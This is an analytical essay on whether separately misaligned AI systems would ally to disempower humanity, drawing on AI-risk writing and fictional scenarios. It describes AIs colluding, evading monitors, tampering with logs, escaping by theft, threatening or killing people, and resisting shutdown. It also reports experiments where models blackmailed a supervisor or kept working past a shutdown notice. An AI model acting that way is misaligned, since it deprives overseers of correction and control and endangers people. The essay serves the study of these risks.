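# Would separate misaligned AI systems ally against humanity?

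## The claim and the premises it rests on

Some writers on AI risk argue that AI systems with different goals could join forces to take control of the world from humans, even though each would want that control for its own purpose. Many companies are building powerful AI systems, and a common hope is that if those systems have different goals, they will keep one another in check, so that none can overpower humanity. If these writers are right, the systems might instead settle their differences at humanity's expense. Game theorists, economists and scholars of international relations have long studied similar problems among people, firms and states.

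Suppose two rival companies each build a highly capable AI. Neither company intends it, but system A ends up aiming to get as many approval ratings as possible onto as many computers as possible, and system B ends up aiming to prove theorems. Neither system has any use for what the other wants. But humans can switch off the data centres that both systems run in, and they own chips, electricity and land that both could use. Either company would also retrain or delete its system if it found out what the system was aiming for. According to the claim, A and B would do better to remove human control together and divide the resources than to serve their makers or fight each other first.

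### Misalignment, disempowerment and convergent aims

A and B are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals that their makers and users did not intend and would not accept. An aligned AI pursues what the people it works for intend. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky traces misalignment to training by trial and error. People reinforce behaviour that looks good to them, so a system with a quite different aim can earn the same reward by behaving well while evaluators watch. System A's goal is close to one of his examples, an AI that seeks digital records of human approval. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise stress that many different goals can lead to the same conduct in training. "Goal" and "want" are used here in the sense in which a chess program aims at checkmate: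 it picks the moves that lead there, which doesn't require feelings.

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Karnofsky includes cases where AIs contain people to stop them from interfering, without killing them.

Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, is the reason to expect A and B to have anything in common. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists survival, resources and protection from having one's goals changed among those aims. B, for example, can't prove theorems if someone switches it off, and would prove few if its company retrained it to write advertising copy. Karnofsky accepts the reasoning but finds it less convincing than the rest of his case, and grants that an AI could have unintended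 aims that never lead it to resist shutdown or seek more control.

### The argument in six premises

AI systems that need the same things will not necessarily become allies, just as two farmers who both need water may share a well or fight over it. The argument that common needs would lead AI systems to act together against humans depends on six premises.

1. Each AI would gain from human disempowerment (see *A shared interest among AIs with different goals*).
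2. The gain exceeds what the AI could get by trading with humans (see *Taking from humans compared with trading with them*).
3. An alliance of AIs would be strong enough to overpower humans and whatever defends them (see *Winning coalitions and the bargaining value of a weak player*).
4. The AIs would prefer one another to humans as partners (see *Balance of power and balance of threat*, *Whether humans can be parties to a binding deal*, *Whether the main division would run between AIs and humans* and *How humans treat AI systems, and shared grievance*).
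5. They could act together without one of them defecting early, for instance by exposing the plan (see *Collective action and the problem of who moves first*).
6. The alliance would hold long enough to succeed (see *The fear of being the next one excluded*).

The gain in the first premise may be defensive. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Humans fear that an AI will get the upper hand, the AI expects them to try to shut it down, and both may have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. MIRI adds that humans could threaten one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in every field) by building a second with different goals. That gives A a reason to want humans out of the way, but also a reason to fear B, which already exists. The first premise therefore gives the two AIs a common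 interest but doesn't establish whether it outweighs what divides them.

Trade is the obvious alternative to seizure. Economists since David Ricardo have held that even a party that is better at everything can profit from trading with a weaker one. MIRI's answer is that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker, and it offers horses as the precedent: once people had cars, they did not go on trading with horses. But MIRI has in mind an AI that wins almost certainly and keeps everything. An ally faces worse terms. Let *V* be the value to A of all that the alliance would win, *s* the fraction of that value that A would receive, *p* the probability of success, and *T* what A would get by going on trading with humans. If failure leaves A with nothing, joining pays only when

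*p* × *s* × *V* > *T*.

If an alliance has even odds of success and an AI would get half the prize, the prize has to be worth more than four times the trade. Adding members may raise *p*, but it usually shrinks *s*. *T* is small for an AI whose makers are about to discover its real goal and delete it, so the same AI might refuse an alliance one month and accept it the next, when discovery is close.

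The third premise, that the AIs are strong enough to win, depends on who opposes them. Karnofsky does not think they would need to be geniuses. Systems about as capable as a skilled human could come to outnumber people, because companies would deploy them throughout the economy and they could copy themselves. But humans might not fight alone. If a third system, C, is aligned, A and B would have to beat it too.

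Karnofsky gives two reasons for the fourth premise. Agreements between AIs could be easier to verify and enforce than agreements with people, and AIs might be willing to wipe out humans and radically reshape the world, which it would be hard to get humans to agree to. The second reason is nearly true by definition, at least if the plan is to wipe people out. The first is a guess about technology, and it is in tension with a point MIRI stresses, that developers cannot read a model's goals from its internal workings. A would have the same difficulty reading B's goals unless it had much better tools than its developers.

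The last two premises concern betrayal, before the attempt and during it. B could report A to the humans in the hope of a reward, or cooperate at first and then turn on A when they are close to succeeding. Karnofsky supposes that AIs that had defeated humanity would then divide the world, either by making a deal or by fighting over it. An AI that expects to lose that fight has a reason to stay out of the alliance.

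The conclusion needs all six premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assessed a different six-premise argument, about catastrophe from power-seeking AI in general, by estimating the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. He arrived at roughly 5 percent by 2070, and later raised that to more than 10 percent. If each premise of the alliance argument has an 80 percent chance given those before it, the same method gives the conclusion a probability of about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, the probability is about 53 percent. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show that the result depends heavily on the conditional judgments, because a single fact, such as a very wide gap in ability between AIs and humans, could make several premises more likely at once.

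### What counts as an alliance

An alliance is coordinated action by parties that keep their own different goals. It needs no treaty and perhaps no messages, but each party's actions must depend on what it expects the other to do. For example, party A acts only because it expects party B to act too. People often confuse alliances with four other situations.

One is shared goals. Karnofsky treats as a separate danger the possibility that common training methods might give AIs from many developers the same unintended aim. In the comments on *The Problem* at the web forum LessWrong, one commenter expected dozens or hundreds of AI designs, organised into competing firms, and thought that competition could make the whole better behaved than its parts. Another replied that the agents might all be instances of a few scheming models, and that two instances of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips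 would not care which of them made the paperclips. Such instances have nothing to bargain over, so the premises about partners and betrayal hardly apply to them, and many copies of one model count here as a single party. Systems can have similar goals without sharing them, however. If A wants ratings for itself and a second system wants ratings for *itself*, they are rivals.

A and B might instead merge by building a successor that values ratings and theorems in some agreed proportion, and handing everything over to it. After the handover there would be only one agent, so A and B could no longer betray each other. A merger could be how an alliance secures its bargain, but until the handover A and B have the usual problems of trust.

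AIs can also be disastrous for humans without coordinating. MIRI describes an AI whose fast-growing industry makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, through waste products and heat. Two AIs could do this while ignoring each other. Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment allows for such cases, because it covers power-seeking that is enough "in aggregate" to disempower humanity. Showing that AIs are unlikely to ally would therefore not show that humans are safe.

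B might also notice A copying itself to an outside server and say nothing, because nobody asked or because a report would draw attention to B. This is an alliance only if B keeps quiet because it expects A to do the same for it. If a model fails to report another model in a test, it is a poor monitor, but its silence is weak evidence that it would take risks to help the other.

### How many parties there are

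Three developers lead the field in late 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities supports this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by 11 November. The count rises if it includes developers a few months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best models that anyone can download with the best proprietary ones open to the public, and found on 3 December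 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. That makes at least five developers within about six months of the front, and Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. The cut-off matters because three parties can form only four alliances of two or more members, while five can form 26 and ten can form 1,013. Counting developers is also only a rough way to count goals, since one company may train several models with different goals, and models from different companies may share the same goals.

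### Three strengths of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that misaligned AIs would ally against humans by default. The moderate version is that an alliance is likely if all the powerful AIs are misaligned and far more capable than humans. The weak version is only that an alliance is possible, so nobody should treat rivalry among AIs as a safeguard.

Karnofsky's remarks support the weak version. He grants that AIs with different goals might balance one another, but says that "counting on it would make me very nervous". Defending this version requires a coherent scenario that is too probable to ignore. To refute it, a critic would have to show that at least one of the six premises almost always fails, which is hard to do for systems that do not exist yet. The strong version is harder to defend because it requires all six premises to hold in ordinary circumstances, including when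 some AIs are loyal and humans still control the data centres.

The moderate version depends heavily on its two conditions, that every powerful AI is misaligned and that all of them far outclass humans. If every powerful AI is misaligned, none would warn humans out of loyalty, though one might do so out of self-interest. If all of them far outclass humans, an alliance would have more strength than it needs, and humans would have less to offer in trade. The open questions are then mostly about how the AIs would deal with one another. But the conditions may not hold at the critical time. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic of MIRI argued that AIs roughly as good as humans might exist for several years before vastly superior ones, and judged an AI takeover about a third as likely if the world got a three-year window of that kind. During such a window, humans would live among AIs of mixed loyalty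 and limited strength, a situation the moderate version doesn't cover.

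## How the argument is stated in AI risk writing and scenarios

The writers who popularized this argument seldom state all six premises. Most give it a paragraph or two, in reply to the hope that rival AIs will keep one another in check, and they rely on different premises. The fullest versions are two works of fiction that describe, month by month, how an alliance might form.

### Superintelligences that can read one another's code

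Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives the bluntest version of the argument in *AGI ruin*, which he posted on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. The post is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 34 he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He holds that the natural equilibrium (a state in which no party gains by changing course alone) is for the twenty to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

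Suppose an AI system, A, adopts a rule never to attack any party that has verifiably adopted the same rule. Another system, B, reads A's code, sees that the rule will hold, and adopts it too. A person might sincerely promise the same thing, but has no code for A to read and can't check A's code. The rule then protects only A and B, even though neither is hostile to people.

Item 35 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes how using one AI to check another could fail. An AI that secretly wants staples designs nanomachines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the designs. The designer doesn't know what the inspector wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the designs. An inspector that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve them. For readers who distrust the decision theory behind this example, Yudkowsky offers a simpler one.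 The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans, and a superhuman inspector can see from the code that the superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs.

Both items rest on the fourth premise, that AIs would prefer one another to humans as partners, and they support it by claiming that AIs could verify each other's commitments. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences couldn't make the staples commitment, and that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code, so neither item covers a period in which AIs are only about as capable as people. Both assume without argument that a superintelligence could read networks that their own developers can't. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why all twenty should cooperate, when eleven could make the same sort of pact against humanity and the other nine (see *The fear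 of being the next one excluded*). A 2023 essay by Ruthenis and an exchange between Davidson and Finnveden discuss whether humans are shut out of such deals (see *Whether humans can be parties to a binding deal*).

### Defeat humanity first, divide the world later

Karnofsky's answer, also from 2022, requires much less capability from the AIs. In his Cold Takes piece, he considers systems that companies build with today's methods while racing one another and taking no special precautions. These AIs may be no more capable than a skilled person, so his suggestion that they could trust one another's agreements more easily can't depend on proofs about each other's code.

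Karnofsky's version is distinctive because the allies divide the world only after they have won it. Such an alliance is easier to start, because nobody has to agree on shares in advance, but each ally must take the risk without knowing *s*, its share of the prize. His answer therefore relies on the last two premises, that the AIs could act together and that the alliance would hold, and he offers little argument for either.

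He had offered none in an earlier piece, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. There he supposes that people, "for some weird reason", consistently design AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether such AIs would win. The piece is therefore an argument for the third premise, strength. It can't be cited as a reason to think that AIs would unite, because he assumes from the start that they do.

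### A city of sociopaths governed by children

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that answers readers' questions. One of the answers, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, makes the argument through an analogy in which a few children nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The children benefit at first because the sociopaths are split into warring factions. They also use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the children would stay in power once the sociopaths could grab the chest.

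So far the argument is about strength, since paying informers works only while the children control the payment. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that, instead of candy, the children want the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. The ritual stands for using misaligned AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, after which those AIs would never have another chance at the resources of the universe. The sociopaths have the most reason to look for ways to collude when the ritual is almost complete.

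The deadline strengthens the fifth premise, acting together, which the other short versions barely support. If humans are about to succeed at alignment, *T*, the value of continuing to trade with them, falls for every misaligned AI at about the same time, and each can infer that it is falling for the others too. Human progress would therefore set a time to act for AIs that could never have agreed on one.

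Yudkowsky and Soares add that models can already send each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately, and that some models produce strange gibberish that other models rate highly. If so, AIs would have a way to communicate secretly, but the messages are not evidence of what AIs with different goals would agree on.

The analogy's main weakness is that every adult in the city is a sociopath, so nobody protects the children out of loyalty. The outcome could be different if some capable adults were loyal. The children could also lose power without any alliance, if one faction beats the others and takes the chest alone. The analogy therefore gives better support to the conclusion that the children lose power than to the conclusion that the factions unite.

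Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that. In a companion answer, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they are unsure whether several AIs of comparable ability will exist, and find it plausible that a single one will dominate after some breakthrough. If there are several, they think the AIs might merge, by building a joint successor or fusing their minds directly, and so avoid losses from competing. Humans lose in all of these cases, but only some involve an alliance.

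### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) presents the argument as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy, but they call the scenario one of many possible futures and say they are not particularly attached to it.

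The scenario has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using a misaligned system, Agent-4, despite warnings from its own researchers, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. It has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, and the government nearly always takes its advice. China's DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman early that year, but it alone understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. Its goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, but the two agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

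Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs run the factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose peace. Each country will replace its AI with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposedly meant to make both nations flourish but actually combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs. It waits and builds until mid-2030, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

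Agent-5 is the more capable party to this deal and has the trust of the American government. DeepCent-2 has the same kind of access in Beijing. Without DeepCent-2, there would be no arms race to justify handing factories and weapons to AIs, and no Chinese signature on the treaty. It could also warn its own government about Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues give one motive for the compromise, that the AIs didn't want to have to fight each other. DeepCent-2 would also have reason to offer its cooperation while Agent-5 still finds it useful, because a rival that is already smarter and still improving would probably beat it later. It is harder to see how much Agent-5 would concede, and the scenario doesn't specify each AI's share. According to a note, the Chinese system's goals also have a place in the final "utopia" and the details didn't seem important, but those details would matter to an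 AI deciding whether to join.

An appendix to *AI 2027* explains how Consensus-1 also enforces the deal, so that neither side has to trust the other. The two sides design Consensus-1 together and then replace their old systems with it in stages, each monitoring the other. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure and all of its adversary's at the same time. Either side can hide a few datacentres, but the new system will hunt them down once it runs on most of that side's infrastructure.

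This protection is weakest at the start, and against the stronger party. Suppose that strength is just computing power and that one side has twice as much as the other, as OpenBrain has compared with DeepCent in August 2027 of the scenario. If the stronger side cheats after replacing a fraction *r* of its systems, it has 2(1 − *r*) against 2*r* + 1 for the replacements and the weaker side combined, so its force is larger until *r* reaches one quarter. The weaker side could insist that the stronger go first, but something else would still have to keep Agent-5 to its word between the secret agreement in 2028 and that point. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say what would, though the threat of exposure might.

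The mechanism also requires the AIs to know how to give a successor exactly the goals they intend. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that whoever can align a superintelligence to a company's specification can align one to a treaty. *AI 2027 Response*, a reply to the scenario, questions whether Agent-4 would be eager to build its own replacement. It estimates a 58.2 percent chance that Agent-4 would cause a delay of three months or more, through deliberate underperformance or sabotage, if it doubted that the replacement would share its goals. An AI with such doubts about its own successor would have more doubts about one it designed jointly with a rival.

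In the other ending, the slowdown, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned, and in July 2028 it secretly asks Safer-4, without the Chinese government's knowledge, what it would offer for betraying China. Safer-4 bargains on behalf of the Americans and reports the whole discussion to the White House. Because its side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space. DeepCent-2 gets the rest, plus a few percent more for letting the United States overthrow the Chinese government. Consensus-1 enforces this deal too.

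DeepCent-2 evidently has no preference for AIs as such. It deals with whoever holds power on the other side, which in the slowdown ending is an AI loyal to humans. The race ending therefore depends little on the premise that AIs prefer one another as partners. It depends much more on the assumptions that both leading AIs are misaligned and that both governments trust them almost completely. Kokotajlo and the economist Robin Hanson have also debated where the main division would run (see *Whether the main division would run between AIs and humans*).

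### Agent-4, Deep-1 and the settlement with Elara-3

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) looks more closely at how such an alliance might begin. The project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, and by July 2026 it was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario's author, who signs the commentary as Steven, wrote it at the start of 2026 in a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. The two main changes from *AI 2027* are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists when humans move to shut it down.

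In September 2027 Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may soon discover its real goals. If it escaped on its own, it would have little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead, Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. At DeepCent the copy meets Deep-1, which is also misaligned and already effectively runs the company. Deep-1 gets around DeepCent's monitoring, learns of Agent-4's predicament and decides to cooperate. Steven likens the result to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems working throughout DeepCent's research, but it remains an alliance because each system keeps its own goals.

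Agent-4 contributes research insights that make Deep-1 so much more capable that DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Deep-1 contributes computing power and cover, and it steers Chinese experts towards doubting the American evidence against Agent-4. In his commentary, Steven explains why neither betrays the other. Each would do best to cooperate while that is advantageous and defect once it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, and without its partner each would probably end up powerless beside the United States. The alliance therefore lasts only until one of them can do without the other. It requires much less than the one Yudkowsky describes, since neither AI has to prove anything about the other's code.

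Meanwhile the American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's model, to evaluate each other, although the sociopath analogy is meant to discourage using one AI to judge another. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Agent-4 has tampered with its logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts get ambiguous results, but the president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. By then copies of it are running elsewhere. In November Agent-4 releases its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and offers its services to several dozen governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start to use it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control over drones and missiles, and Agent-4 works with terrorist groups on biological weapons.

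Even so, the two AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would not help, because the United States has more computing power and would use it to make Elara-3 more capable than either of them. The 10 percent is the characters' estimate, not the AI Futures Project's forecast.

The figure allows a rough check on how stable the alliance was. If the two AIs would have split a conquered world two to one in Deep-2's favour, as they later split their portion of space, the joint attempt was worth about 6.7 percent of the world to Deep-2 and 3.3 percent to Agent-4. Either would have done better alone if its own chance of winning exceeded that percentage. When the joint odds are poor, even a small chance of winning alone is reason enough to leave, so the alliance holds only if each AI has almost no chance without the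 other.

On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if AI progress continues. Elara-3 advises restraint, and the United States retaliates only against Iran's drone infrastructure. The two allies, Deep-2 and Agent-4, conclude that they probably can't push the escalation far enough, and they propose a settlement to Elara-3. Deep-2 would receive 50 percent of space, Agent-4 would receive 25 percent, and Elara-3 would hold the other 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 could also do as it sees fit with Earth, which the other two care little about.

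Agent-4 and Deep-2 thus get three quarters of space although they would probably lose a war. Steven explains that Elara-3 objects to the death and destruction a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would accept a smaller share rather than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to indifferent about risk. Deep-2 gets twice Agent-4's share because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership, which is much more powerful than any government that hosts Agent-4. Still, the allies exchange a 10 percent chance of controlling everything for a promise of 75 percent, and a human side less afraid of war might have refused. Kokotajlo says in his comments that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out.

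Mutual dependence can't secure this larger deal, because Elara-3 might soon be strong enough to dispose of the other two, or those two might acquire a decisive weapon. The parties first shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and send inspectors to the rest. Over the next year they manufacture chips that can run only Consensus-1, which will enforce both the public arms treaty and the secret division of space.

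In the LessWrong comments on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, one reader objected that the story doesn't explain what "cooperation" means, or how control of resources passes from companies to AIs. Another replied that this happens when an AI has enough loyal military power to keep everyone else away from the resources. The objection is a good one, because until then Deep-2 has little of its own to bring to an alliance, and DeepCent's staff could in principle take away what it has.

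A scenario this long can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each step could follow from the one before, but not that the path is likely. Every added detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable as a whole, and the writer chooses the branches. Steven finds it plausible that the deal holds or that it collapses into world war, and he followed the first branch largely because it was easier to model. He was surprised that his ending came so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He can't tell whether the resemblance reflects reality or a lack of imagination, since he took Consensus-1 from that earlier scenario. The two stories therefore shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

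Writing down the steps exposed a gap. Kokotajlo comments that before this scenario he "hadn't really considered carefully" what two different misaligned AIs would do if one were stolen and given to the other to study. He was speaking only of that situation. But he is also the first-named author of a scenario whose race ending depends on a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and if he had not examined how such a partnership would start, probably few others had.

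The AI alliance in the 2026 scenario forms, holds together, and then settles with the humans it set out to overthrow. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences leave humanity out because humans can't verify anything about them. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 does this for the Americans, who keep Earth and a quarter of space. The Chinese leaders, advised only by Deep-2, sign the same treaty believing it is much narrower than it is, and they eventually lose their country.

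## A shared interest among AIs with different goals

The alliance argument starts from the premise that each misaligned AI would gain if humans were disempowered. The main support for this premise is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence* that both expect a superintelligent agent to seek survival, resources, self-improvement and unchanged goals, even if nobody knows what it desires. The content of the goal hardly matters, because system A, which wants approval ratings, and system B, which wants theorems, both have to keep running to get them.

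In his definition, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. Critics tend to grant that survival and resources are useful, but they deny that usefulness alone makes agents likely to pursue them, let alone at humanity's expense.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

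*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the idea. It models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. One state can represent shutdown, which the agent can never leave.

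The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown the best place to end up, and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could stay. The new function favours staying on. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. Randomly assigning ten different rewards to those states gives shutdown the highest reward one time in ten, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown the other nine times.

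Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 in the shutdown state and 2/3 in a state where the agent can choose freely between two places to stay. With *n* places to choose from, power is *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one place to two therefore adds about 0.17, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. In this simple case, the first extra option adds the most power, and each later one adds less. Extra resources could be worth much more for a goal without a ceiling, such as A's goal of getting as many ratings as possible.

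The theorems assume optimal agents in finite worlds. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later extended the approach to other kinds of decision-making, and they acknowledge that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. A more important limitation for an argument about alliances is that the original model has only one agent, so a second AI could appear only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they did not prove this and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

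The word "most" also needs care, because the theorem gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges this counting with a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each involving something like counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so developers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. If we reject this conclusion because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then we can infer little about what agents want from the number of states, and the count no longer supports the prediction about shutdown either.

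Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a further theorem about goals that an agent learns in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal. It cites this theorem and Turner's to argue that power-seeking is more than a hypothesis about future superintelligences. However, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training places no constraint on an agent's rewards in any situation it has not yet met. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares this to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino one. Current models do apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly.

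Thorstad gives good reasons not to infer a probability from the theorems, but the objections don't apply to the simpler point that B can't prove anything while it is switched off. It remains uncertain how much B would risk or destroy to stay on.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what it would have to give up, the odds of success and the alternatives. Gallow therefore models a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would rationally choose. In a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. But he also finds three weak biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, towards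 preserving its desires, and towards acts that leave it more choices later, and none towards survival or resources as such.

These biases give A and B reasons both for and against revolt. A bias toward preserving its desires gives each system a reason to avoid retraining. But revolting against humanity leaves a great deal to chance, and so does staying under the control of humans, who may change their minds.

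Even the bias against retraining is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, on the other hand, suggest that Gallow may understate the incentive to seek power. He deals mostly with single decisions, while a dangerous bid for power would be a long series of them, in which early gains open up later choices.

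*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends convergence in a way that allows for such series. Tarsney argues that an agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so survival takes no options away and normally adds some. He thinks the same reasoning supports acquiring resources, though less firmly. His strongest result is that an agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than to have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. Most such agents would be tempted by something close to absolute power, unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world of many powerful parties, where none can hope for near-absolute power, he expects convergence to predict much less.

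An alliance falls between these two situations. No member gets everything, but each could get nearly complete control over its own part if they divided the world and kept to the division. So Tarsney's result gives A and B a strong motive only if they expect the division to last.

An AI that would benefit from power might still not be willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise have some concern for humans alongside its unintended goals. Misalignment alone doesn't rule this out, since even a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea can be misaligned. As evidence that models grasp such limits, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect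 everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because a system hiding its aims would give the same answer.

AIs with modest goals are a more serious problem for the premise. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present his argument, extreme amounts of power don't generally promote a goal better than moderate amounts do. They reply that this depends on the goal. More power nearly always helps with an open-ended goal like "maximise pleasure", which has no limit in time or space, but world domination would do little to further a closed-ended goal like "have fun tonight".

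Suppose B wanted only ten particular proofs and had a 99 percent chance of finishing them under human control. Controlling the world could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. If a failed revolt meant deletion before B had finished, joining would make sense only if the revolt was more than 99 percent likely to succeed. Deadlines have a similar effect. An AI whose task ends on Friday gains nothing from a takeover that takes until Saturday, and it might oppose the takeover because a war could cut off its electricity before the task is done.

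Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect open-ended goals anyway, because developers have strong incentives to build systems that pursue them. They may be right about an AI that runs a company or a research programme, but this is a prediction about products and training, and no theorem can settle it. The premise that *each* AI would gain is therefore too strong. It is plausible for AIs that have open-ended goals, care little about people and face a real prospect of shutdown or retraining. An alliance would have to draw its members from that group, and the AIs outside it might report the plan.

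### Experiments on shutdown

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews early tests of whether current models resist being switched off. In one test, which Anthropic described when it released Claude 4 in 2025, the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

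Thorstad regards a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

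Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the prompt added that models should comply even if it interfered with their current task. Its rate dropped to 2 percent when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate.

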